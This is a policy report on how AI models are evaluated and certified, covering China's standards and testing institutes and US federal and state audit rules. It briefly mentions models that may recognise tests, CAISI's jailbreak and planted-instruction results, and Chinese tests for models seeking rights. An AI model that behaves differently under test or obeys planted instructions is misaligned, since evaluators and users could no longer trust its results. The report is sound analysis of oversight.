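"Certified safe for clinical use" would mislead the hospital even if the laboratory had done excellent work. A better certificate might read:

> Version 4.2 of the model, running in version 7 of the drafting software, omitted no recorded drug allergy in 30,000 discharge letters from adult cardiology wards at three hospitals. For similar letters, the 95% upper bound on the omission rate is 1 in 10,000. The laboratory did not test letters from children's wards, deliberate attacks or the developer's data security. This result expires on 1 June 2027, or as soon as either version changes.

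Kalkar and colleagues would also record who makes the final decision, which matters here because a doctor who reads every draft may catch an omission. OpenAI recommends that reports state the claim the test was designed to check and the evidence that the result is valid. For this certificate, that evidence would include how the laboratory detected omissions and whether it looked for signs that the model recognised the test.

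The model version will probably change before the certificate expires, but the expiry date still protects the hospital if the developer alters the model without announcing it, or if the hospital's patients and notes gradually change. The certifier could also withdraw the certificate early after an accident or a new kind of attack.

Some evaluators already write roughly this way. In a summary published on 9 November, METR (2026) judged it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. It dated its observations to 23 September, said it had tested an early snapshot through an API, and disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text. It also referred readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information.

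A certifier should also be free to report "insufficient evidence". Suppose the standard allows one omission in 10,000 letters. The certifier can pass the model if the upper bound on its failure rate is within that limit, and fail it if the lower bound is above the limit. Many results will meet neither condition.

| Omissions found | What the result shows (95% bounds) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 300 letters | The rate could be as high as 1 in 100 | Insufficient evidence |
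| 1 in 300 letters | The rate is probably above 1 in 10,000 | Fail |
| 0 in 30,000 letters | The rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Pass |
| 1 in 30,000 letters | The rate could be above or below the limit | Insufficient evidence |

One omission in 300 letters is enough to fail a model, because a model that met the limit would make at least one omission in only about 3% of such tests.

If a laboratory can only pass or fail a model, it will be tempted to pass any model that makes no errors in the test, and a bad model is more likely to manage that when the test is short. A model that omits an allergy from one letter in a hundred has a 74% chance of making no errors over 30 letters, but only a 5% chance over 300. If the laboratory can also return a verdict of "inconclusive", a developer gains nothing from a short test or from withholding the access that a longer one would need.

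Developers may complain that buyers will read "insufficient evidence" as a fail, and some buyers probably will. For the most serious risks, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further in *Declare and Justify*, proposing that regulation require developers to justify the assumptions behind an evaluation, such as that it covers all the important threats and draws out the model's full ability. If a developer cannot do so, they argue, AI development should halt, as it should if the evaluation had found unacceptable danger. They thought many of these assumptions could not yet be well justified, so their rule might have stopped a great deal of work in 2024.

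Testing alone would nearly always end in "insufficient evidence" for very rare disasters. To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses, a laboratory would need to run about three billion realistic trials without a failure. A certifier would also need other evidence, such as the developer's safeguards and its monitoring of the model in use.

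## How does China divide the work between companies, testing institutes and regulators?

China checks large models in two ways. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, registers generative AI services before public release and focuses on the content they produce. State institutes under the industry ministry offer voluntary tests, which developers use mainly to show customers how good their models are. Many of these developers also help draft the standards used for registration and testing.

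### State bodies and private ones

The industry ministry, MIIT, promotes the AI industry and plans its standards. Two of its institutes do much of the practical work. CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) is a think tank that has evaluated AI systems since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes. CESI (the China Electronics Standardization Institute) drafts standards and tests models.

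Two committees of the national standards body write the most important standards. TC260 covers cybersecurity, including the safety of generative AI. TC28/SC42 covers AI in general and is the Chinese counterpart of SC 42, the international committee. CESI runs its secretariat, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). (SESEC is a European project that keeps a standards expert in China.)

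| Body | Tie to the state | Role with large models |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulator | Registers generative AI services |
| MIIT | Ministry | Promotes the industry and plans its standards |
| CAICT | Part of MIIT | Tests models and issues certificates |
| CESI | Part of MIIT | Drafts standards and tests models |
| TC260 and TC28/SC42 | Committees of the national standards body | Write national standards |
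| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | Managed by CAICT | Brings companies and universities together |
| Internet Society of China | Industry association | Issues group standards |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed institute | Builds models and runs a testing platform |
| Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and others | Mostly private companies | Build models and help to draft standards |

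Very few of these bodies are clearly non-governmental. CAICT manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, although the alliance's name suggests a private group of companies. Associations can publish "group standards" without going through a national committee. The Internet Society of China published one in 2025, *Artificial intelligence—Technical requirements and testing methods for large-scale pre-trained model*, two weeks after a national standard on much the same subject came out.

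Not all developers are private. China Mobile is state-owned, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state now owns part of DeepSeek and that both central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups.

University researchers probably come closest to being outside evaluators. Jiang, Li and Miao tested models in Chinese and English for the University of Hong Kong's business school, partly to help users choose between them (*Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models*). On the mainland, the leading universities are public, and several helped draft the national standards.

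### From the developer's own test to registration

The main guide for a developer in Beijing that wants to release a chatbot to the public is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard known as GB/T 45654. TC260 proposed and administers the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" means that it is recommended rather than mandatory, but developers have a strong reason to follow it because one of its purposes is to support registration.

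The developer first has to reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and filter the rest. For the finished model, the standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It also calls for a bank of questions the model should refuse and another of questions it should answer. The latter cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything sensitive.

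The standard's suggested methods set these thresholds:

| Check | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
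| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The test gives most weight to politics and discrimination, which account for 17 of the 31 risks. Each of these 17 needs at least 50 questions in the main bank, compared with 20 for each of the other risks. The 90% threshold applies to the whole sample, with no separate threshold for any single risk.

This leaves a large gap. Seven of the risks concern violations of other people's rights, such as invasion of privacy, defamation and damage to someone's health. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum of 20 on each risk, these seven make up 7% of the questions. A model could answer all of them unacceptably and still score about 93%. An assessor who broke the results down by category would notice, but the standard does not require such a breakdown.

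The standard's final list of 31 risks includes neither deception by AI systems nor the production of biological weapons, both of which worry evaluators elsewhere. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that an early draft of the technical document behind the standard mentioned these long-term risks, but the first draft of the national standard did not refer to them.

The developer can do all this testing itself, which ISO calls first-party assessment. The standard is written for providers of AI services, though regulators and third-party evaluators can also use its methods as a reference. The developer must assess the model again after an important update, but can do this in-house too. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, questions how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release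 new versions quickly.

State officials then review the service. For example, Mercedes-Benz wanted to offer Chinese drivers a virtual assistant built with Skylark, a model from the company that owns the video app Douyin. Beijing recommended it for registration, and several national authorities, including the internet regulator, reviewed and approved it, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). By 11 November 2025, 163 models from Beijing had completed the process.

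A hospital that wants software for discharge letters may not benefit from this system, because the standard defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public and may not cover a tool that only doctors use. If the hospital chose a model already registered for public use, it would know that the model had passed a content test. But only 40 of the 2,000 questions need to cover the accuracy and usefulness of sensitive services such as medical information.

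### What the voluntary tests add

The internet regulator had registered 401 generative models by June 2025, according to CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), so registration does little to distinguish good models from mediocre ones. Buyers comparing them need other evidence, and CAICT and CESI both provide some.

The safety tests on CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, look for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". Some go beyond what registration covers and check whether a model appeals for rights of its own or shows "anti-human inclinations", which may reflect a concern about losing control of AI. CAICT also issues certificates. CAICT's *CTTL issued the first LLM capability evaluation certificate for automotive service platform* announces one for a model from Autohome, an online car service, that a CAICT laboratory had evaluated.

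CESI has a benchmark called LMBench. By July 2025 it had evaluated models from ten organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, and produced a "whitelist" of general-purpose models. It was also helping state-owned companies such as Sinopec and State Grid choose models to build their own systems on. CESI said it wanted LMBench to become a critical reference for such choices.

CESI lists the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025), also known as GB/T 45288.2, among the standards for LMBench. The standard is needed, according to its introduction, because users struggle to judge what they are getting when more than a hundred models and rankings are available, a problem similar to the one Akerlof described. The standard lists the abilities to test, such as summarising, translating and reasoning about causes. Testers must use at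 least 200 items for each ability and average the scores from three runs. Software, people or another large model can mark the answers. Human markers score each answer out of five overall and on each of eight qualities, including truthfulness and harmfulness.

The standard includes a scoring method but no pass mark. A tester who used only the minimum of 200 items would usually miss an error that occurs once in a thousand letters, such as an omitted allergy.

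*Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that companies join CAICT's evaluations largely so they can show their scores to potential customers. A place on CESI's whitelist may be worth more than a score, since some of the country's biggest buyers use CESI's advice. In those cases CESI is working for the buyer, which is close to what ISO calls a second-party assessment and gives CESI a good reason to be strict.

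A good test result can now also help a developer raise money from investors before it has many customers. The Shanghai Stock Exchange announced new listing guidelines for large-model companies on 18 June 2026, in *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set*. The guidelines, *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*, are meant for promising companies that do not yet have much revenue. Such a company must show that it leads its field technically and should discuss, among other things, its ranking over the past year in mainstream Chinese or foreign evaluations.

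### The first companies to pass

The close ties between drafting and testing first became visible in 2023. China began work on standards for large models in May and announced a task force in July to draft a national standard for testing them. *Baidu, Huawei, and Alibaba to Spearhead China's Effort* (Liao, 2023) named those three companies as the task force's leaders. *Large scale model testing standard set for China* (Wang, 2023) gave a fuller list, with a Shanghai AI innovation centre at the head and six companies as joint leaders. *Baidu going full steam ahead to aid LLMs* (Fan, 2023) reported that a senior Baidu executive said the company would play an active part in designing the national standards.

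Five months later, four models became the first to pass CESI's "Large Model Standard Compliance Assessment", according to Global Times' *Four Chinese generative AI models pass official assessment* (24 December 2023). Three of the four came from companies that jointly led the task force.

| Company | Joint leader of the task force, July 2023 | Among the first to pass, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
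| Alibaba | Yes | Yes |
| Baidu | Yes | Yes |
| 360 | Yes | Yes |
| Tencent | No | Yes |
| China Mobile | Yes | No |
| Huawei | Yes | No |
| iFlytek | Yes | No |

This looks as if companies wrote an exam and then passed it, but the dates complicate that account. CESI cannot have used the finished national standard, because the standards authority issued it on 28 February 2025, 14 months after the test. (SESEC dates its publication to 29 December 2025, but the earlier date is on the cover, and CESI's slides from July 2025 already list the standard under its final number.)

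CESI could have tested the models against a draft of the standard. It ran the test and is listed first among the finished standard's drafters, and the assessment's name implies that some written standard existed. But Global Times mentions only a "framework and indicator system" covering the models' generality, intelligence and security. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, had reported in July that the institute behind the announcement gave no details of the planned standard. No published account seems to identify the text that CESI applied in December, so it remains unproven that these companies passed a test they helped write.

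The overlap does show that three of the companies could have gained an advantage. A company that helps decide which abilities a test should cover can start training its model for them before its competitors know what the test will cover. It can do this without cheating or pressuring the tester.

The overlap does not show that the advantage changed the result. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were among the country's largest technology companies. They might well have passed any reasonable test, and they had the staff to apply early. China had more than 130 large language models at the time, and Global Times does not report how many developers applied or failed. Three joint leaders of the task force were missing from the first group. They may have failed, or they may not have applied. Tencent passed without being a joint leader, though it later appeared among the standard's drafters.

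The December test was not a condition for selling to the public either. KrASIA reported that Baidu's Ernie Bot was among the first eight products approved for public launch in 2023. By November, before the test, it had more than 70 million users, according to Baidu. A lenient pass from CESI could have misled buyers who thought the test was strict, but it would not have released a dangerous model to the public.

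In June 2023, a model from 360 became the first Chinese model to pass CAICT's evaluation of basic capabilities, TechNode (2023) reported. CAICT's working group on large models had vice-chairs from iFlytek, Huawei and Baidu. TechNode does not name 360 among them, so the first company to pass apparently did not hold one of the group's most senior seats.

The link between the organisations that draft standards and those whose models are tested is clearer in 2025 than in 2023. CESI names five of the ten organisations whose models it had evaluated by July: Alibaba, Inspur, Baidu, Zhipu and China Mobile. All five are listed as drafters of GB/T 45288.2, which was finished by then and which CESI listed for its benchmark. However, the standard has more than 70 listed drafters, so a large Chinese developer was more likely than not to be among them. DeepSeek is one of the few well-known developers missing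 from the list.

The list also includes buyers, such as China Southern Power Grid, which was choosing a model with CESI's help. A power company gains nothing from a test that passes bad models, so buyers may have offset some of the developers' influence if they took an active part in the drafting. The list does not show who did the work.

### More standards and a new network

Since 2023 the state has made company participation in standards a formal policy. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) called for at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, and for more than 1,000 companies to apply and promote the standards. The guidelines describe companies as "the mainstay" of the work and make "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry" their goal. The internet regulator, which registers AI services, issued them jointly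 with MIIT, the national planning commission and the standards authority, so it has also endorsed a plan to promote the industry.

Later that year MIIT set up its own AI standards committee, whose work includes assessment and testing. Feng reports in *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members* that its 41 members include staff from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, along with experts from state-owned telecoms companies and universities.

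By SESEC's count, the national AI plan grew from 280 standards in July 2025 to 344 in December. One of the new proposals covers the risks of generative AI, and its main drafters come from Alibaba Cloud, which sells the technology. They also contribute to an international standard on the same subject. They used its framework but planned to change the technical details substantially to suit China. Most of the Chinese experts at the December meeting strongly supported the proposal, and many wanted to publish it before the international version to gain an early lead in shaping the field.

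Foreigners play little part in this work. Siemens was the only foreign company involved in the first two parts of GB/T 45288. A CESI official told the same meeting that China was moving towards a "closed-loop" system, with domestic chips, models and tests. That may reduce China's dependence on other countries, but foreign buyers will find it harder to trust results that nobody outside China has confirmed.

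China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association abroad as its AI safety institute. The association was launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China in international discussions. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. They claim to have government support, and Singer and colleagues find the claim credible, but the exact relationship is unclear.

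The association does not appear to test models itself, though several members do, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also belongs to MIIT and has little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that its role may be to provide support services or represent the interests of industrial development. Because the association is a network, the government does not have to choose one institution as the national evaluator, but no single body is clearly responsible when an evaluation misses something.

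The Shanghai AI Laboratory may have the strongest technical claim to that role. It trains its own large models, and its OpenCompass platform covers hundreds of benchmarks. Graylin and colleagues point out that this experience makes it a better evaluator but also a competitor of the companies it might evaluate. They found little public evidence that it has the legal power to demand access to another developer's model before release. Without that power, it would depend on developers' permission, as METR and Apollo do.

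### Fast coordination or too little distance

One argument for the Chinese system is its speed. China began work on large-model standards in May 2023 and issued GB/T 45288.2 after 21 months. The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in the same month, and the first one written for the Act appeared after 38 months. China had a somewhat easier task, because the European standard has to support legal duties, while the Chinese one is a testing standard with no pass mark, which gives companies less to dispute. Still, Chinese buyers had a common way to measure models in early 2025, which most buyers elsewhere lacked.

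China also does not stand out for the number of companies that help draft its standards. Of the 41 organisations named as drafters of GB/T 45654, the safety standard, 23 (56%) are companies, the same as the corporate share of France's national AI committee. China is in one respect more open than Europe's JTC 21, which does not publish its members. Chinese standards list the drafting organisations and the main individual drafters.

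More unusually, one institute can hold many of these jobs. CESI runs the secretariat of the AI committee, heads the list of drafters on both the safety standard and the testing standard, tests models, and advises state companies on which models to buy. It also belongs to the ministry that promotes the industry. Combining the jobs may save time and expertise. But because CESI does most of the jobs in this chain, there are several fewer points at which another body might object, and no other body in the chain is well placed to do so if CESI makes the test too easy.

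The internet regulator has some independence because it belongs to neither the ministry nor the companies. It is likely to be strict about things that could embarrass the state. So are local governments such as Beijing's, which recommend models for registration. Graylin and colleagues report that China judges its regional leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. Local officials therefore have reason to catch a chatbot that produces subversive material, since it would threaten stability. They have less reason to stop one that gives poor medical advice, even though it might do more harm, because they would give up jobs and growth for a benefit that is much harder to see.

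Graylin and colleagues found that the leading Chinese companies generally treat safety as compliance with rules, and that regulators concentrate on information security and content. Several people in the industry told them that American chip restrictions leave companies with less computing power for safety tests. The companies have an interest in making that argument, but it may be true.

Both readings of the system can therefore be right about different tests. On political content, the state has its own reasons to want a strict result, and working closely with developers probably helps it get one. On quality and reliability, the state wants Chinese companies to succeed, and institutes that share that aim do much of the testing. The main pressure for stricter testing there comes from CESI's work advising state-owned buyers. Private buyers without such an adviser would learn more from CESI's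 whitelist if CESI also published the names of the models it had rejected.

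## How does the United States divide the work between private evaluators and government?

No federal law in the United States requires developers to submit a model to an outside test. A federal agency tests some models before release if their developers agree, and six companies have promised the President that they will hire outside auditors. Four states have passed five laws on private evaluators, but only the one in Illinois will require audits. In China, by contrast, state institutes do much of the testing.

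### Government tests before release

CAISI, the federal government's AI testing body, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these in 2024, and the newsletter Superintelligence reports later ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft signed a parallel, deliberately broader agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute on the same day as its CAISI agreement.

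Such an agreement can help CAISI find a problem before the public does, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary route, under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Much of the order concerns cybersecurity. It sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and provides for classified benchmarks, according to the machine-written summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as one of a series of measures to free the industry from regulation.

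Evaluators can run many tests on a finished model in thirty days. That limit is tighter for a broader review, since METR's researcher needed three weeks at Anthropic to examine only part of its monitoring.

The government kept the framework for these tests confidential. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the President to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They praised the administration's efforts on AI but wanted the framework developed openly because it gives officials priority access to the most advanced systems.

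Officials have a fair reason to keep the test items secret. Developers could train their models on a published list of hacking tasks, and the list might show attackers which abilities worry the government most. But the government could keep the items secret and still publish which models it tested, for how long, for what kinds of risk, and what happens when a model does badly. Gray Swan does something similar when it publishes cheating rates and keeps its scenarios private. Without such details from the government, a buyer cannot distinguish a model that did well in a hard test from one that the government never tested, so the tests can do little for buyers' trust, though they may well make the country safer.

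### Can a national tester promote national firms?

CAISI has been much more open about Chinese models. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), it compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. With a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to obey instructions that an attacker had planted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that American AI "dominates".

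When the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI, it told it to evaluate both American and rival systems and to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. A buyer in Brazil or Indonesia might reasonably wonder whether CAISI's evaluations were meant to promote American systems.

That doesn't make the figures wrong. A gap between 94% and 8% is too large to come from a few badly chosen questions. DeepSeek also publishes its models for download, so any competent laboratory can repeat the test, and somebody would probably notice if CAISI had invented results.

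Bias could more easily enter through the choice of what to test. CAISI measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, but published no matching test for official US government claims. Chinese developers can hardly do well on this measure, because they must satisfy China's internet regulator on political content before offering a chatbot to the public there. The result is therefore nearly useless as a general ranking of honesty, though it can help buyers who are concerned about Chinese propaganda.

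What a tester chooses to publish may matter even more. A tester that reported faults in foreign models but not similar faults in domestic ones would mislead buyers even if every published number were correct. Because the June framework is confidential, outsiders cannot easily rule this out.

A national tester can probably serve both purposes if it applies the same tests to everyone, publishes both sets of results and lets a foreign institute repeat the tests. American developers would also gain from this if their models are as good as Lutnick believes. CAISI's pre-release agreements make this harder, because a developer that expects CAISI to publish unfavorable results can decline to sign the next agreement.

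### The White House Accord

The companies' promises come from the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

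- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
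- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is a sensible design, and roughly how a bank or a listed company organises its own checks, but nothing compels the AI developers to follow it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The terms listed in Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) include "police yourselves".

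Under existing rules against deceptive business practices, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could perhaps act against a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one. But Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models.

Reactions to the Accord were divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) largely welcomed it as a path to self-regulation. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that it would need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. The signatories themselves accept in the Accord that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the Accord to reporters as a start.

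### What the Accord leaves out about auditors

The clause on outside auditors matters most to buyers, but it is very short. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't specify who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The complaint is correct, although Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from rules that required them.

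Two companies could both say that they had kept their promise after very different reviews. One might hire a consultancy for two weeks to confirm that its monitoring software is switched on, even though the consultancy helped design that software the year before. The other might bring in a dozen specialists with no other ties to it and give them four months and access to its staff. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" adds to the uncertainty, because a company could hire someone who only tests models and never looks at its incident records.

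In Mascellino's account of the terms, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and no one is required to show them to the government or customers. The terms also don't specify what happens if the company and its auditor disagree. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they would write much of what their auditors check them against.

Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial ties before the work starts, and have the quality of their work reviewed by outsiders. One possible approach is a new joint service from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter. This may suit a company selling agents to businesses better than one deciding whether to release a model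 with dangerous abilities. Desai also warns that smaller developers will go without assurance if it becomes too expensive.

The Accord had no dates at first. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and agreed a timetable with the six companies in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets it out:

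| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

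Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has to have written the minimum standards it will be audited against. A careful auditor would insist on seeing those standards before agreeing to a scope and a fee, but a company in a hurry to meet the December deadline may prefer an auditor who doesn't.

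In practice, the deadline shows only whether the companies sign contracts, which some have already begun to do. Buyers will learn more from whether any company publishes the scope of its audit and whether the first report includes unfavorable findings.

### Five state laws

State legislators started earlier, and most of their laws concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are government-approved private assessors. The table combines a comparison by Kalkar and colleagues with the text of California's SB 813.

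| Law | Who must be assessed | Who designates the evaluator | Which risks count | Legal benefit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | Risks of an AI system or model | A court may take account of an audit | Designation rules due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but AI auditors must register | Government Operations Agency keeps the register | Not specified | None listed | Registration by 2029 |
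| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody; companies can volunteer | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | Risks and harms that the state specifies | "Evidentiary support" in civil cases | Pilot enacted in May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | No state body; auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" | Catastrophic risks | None listed | 2028 |
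| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Nobody yet; a state commission studies the idea | None yet | None | Study enacted in April 2026 |

California's SB 813 has the most developed rules on who may call itself an IVO. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026 together with AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for more advanced safety. The final law instead gives a smaller task to an existing agency.

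Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an organization applying to become an IVO sends the agency its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. It can later suspend or remove an IVO for misrepresentation, a conflict of interest that impairs its independence or a lapse in cybersecurity, among other things. The agency must write the rules for this process by the start of 2028. The statute sets no deadline for designating IVOs, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as one.

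The assessed company may pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also convene standards working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. So developers will help shape the criteria here too, but they will work alongside their competitors, and a public agency will make the decisions.

SB 813 gives an IVO status but hardly any power. The IVO has no right under it to see a developer's systems or documents, so its access depends on what the developer agrees to in the contract. An IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding, but SB 813 does not require it to publish its findings on any model.

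The legal benefit is also modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, "the fact that an audit has been performed" under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause does not require the system to have passed, so a plaintiff might cite an audit that found faults the developer then ignored.

Larger legal benefits would attract more companies to audits, including careless ones, which have the most to gain. For example, a careful developer might have a 1% chance each year of losing a $100 million lawsuit, and a careless one a 5% chance. If being audited cuts either chance by a fifth, the audit is worth $200,000 a year to the careful developer and $1 million to the careless one. A state that offers strong legal protection therefore needs a strict test. Connecticut, which offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases, at least sets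 the risk standards itself.

Illinois took almost the opposite approach from California. It will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits, but it has not assigned a state body to decide who is qualified to perform them. Auditors need only be "competent" and "financially independent," so a developer could choose a lenient one. Illinois could improve this by accepting only auditors that meet California's criteria, once those exist.

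None of this will soon help the hospital that wants software for discharge letters. The Illinois audits cover catastrophic risks, not errors such as a missing drug allergy, which harm one patient at a time even if many hospitals use the model. Kalkar and colleagues object to this narrow focus and argue that evaluations should also serve the organisations that use AI. Connecticut's pilot covers whole systems and seems closer to what the hospital needs. In California, once IVOs have been designated, the hospital could require the developer by contract to get an audit from one.

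Federal action may override some of the state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against what the White House called a costly patchwork of state rules. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a proposal to override state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in a California Senate press release that his state was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act.

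### Who could stop a release

Federal bills differ most on what happens after a bad result. Kalkar and colleagues summarise two of them. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have CAISI license IVOs to audit frontier models twice a year. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require very large frontier developers to be assessed every six months and leave the licensing to the Commerce Department.

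By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other proposals had appeared. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the news site Transformer reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. None has become law.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence and would override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

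| Proposal | Who licenses or provides the evaluators | Who can stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | CAISI licenses IVOs | No such power in Kalkar and colleagues' summary | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Commerce Department licenses IVOs | No such power in Kalkar and colleagues' summary | Introduced in July, since revised |
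| FRONTIER Act, as revised | A new Commerce regulator sets up evaluations | The government | Not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A new Commerce regulator sets up evaluations | The government, whose approval a developer needs before release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | The government places its own evaluators inside companies | The government, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
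| Anthropic's draft | Nobody; evaluators need no licence | The government, if it convinces a court | Leaked in October, under revision |

The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly in whom uncertainty hurts. Many honest evaluations will end in "insufficient evidence". Under the MONITOR Act, the model would then probably stay unreleased, because the developer needs approval first. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would go on sale, because the government would lack the proof it needs to act.

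Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic's conditions would let the government step in only over an "imminent catastrophic risk" of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. An evaluator might find that a model gives real help with a pathogen without knowing of anybody who plans to use that help. The developer could then release the model before lawyers settled whether the risk was imminent.

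Anthropic's approach has some merit. A regulator that can refuse approval without proving anything could delay useful models for years or favour the companies it likes. A court has to give reasons, and a government that promotes the industry, or has quarrelled with one company in it, may not judge impartially. But a developer has an obvious interest in a rule that gives it the benefit of the doubt.

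The revised FRONTIER Act falls between them. Transformer notes that it sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would know that the government can block a dangerous model but not exactly what requirements a model must meet. The SAFE AI Act draft would bring the most work inside government, and would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

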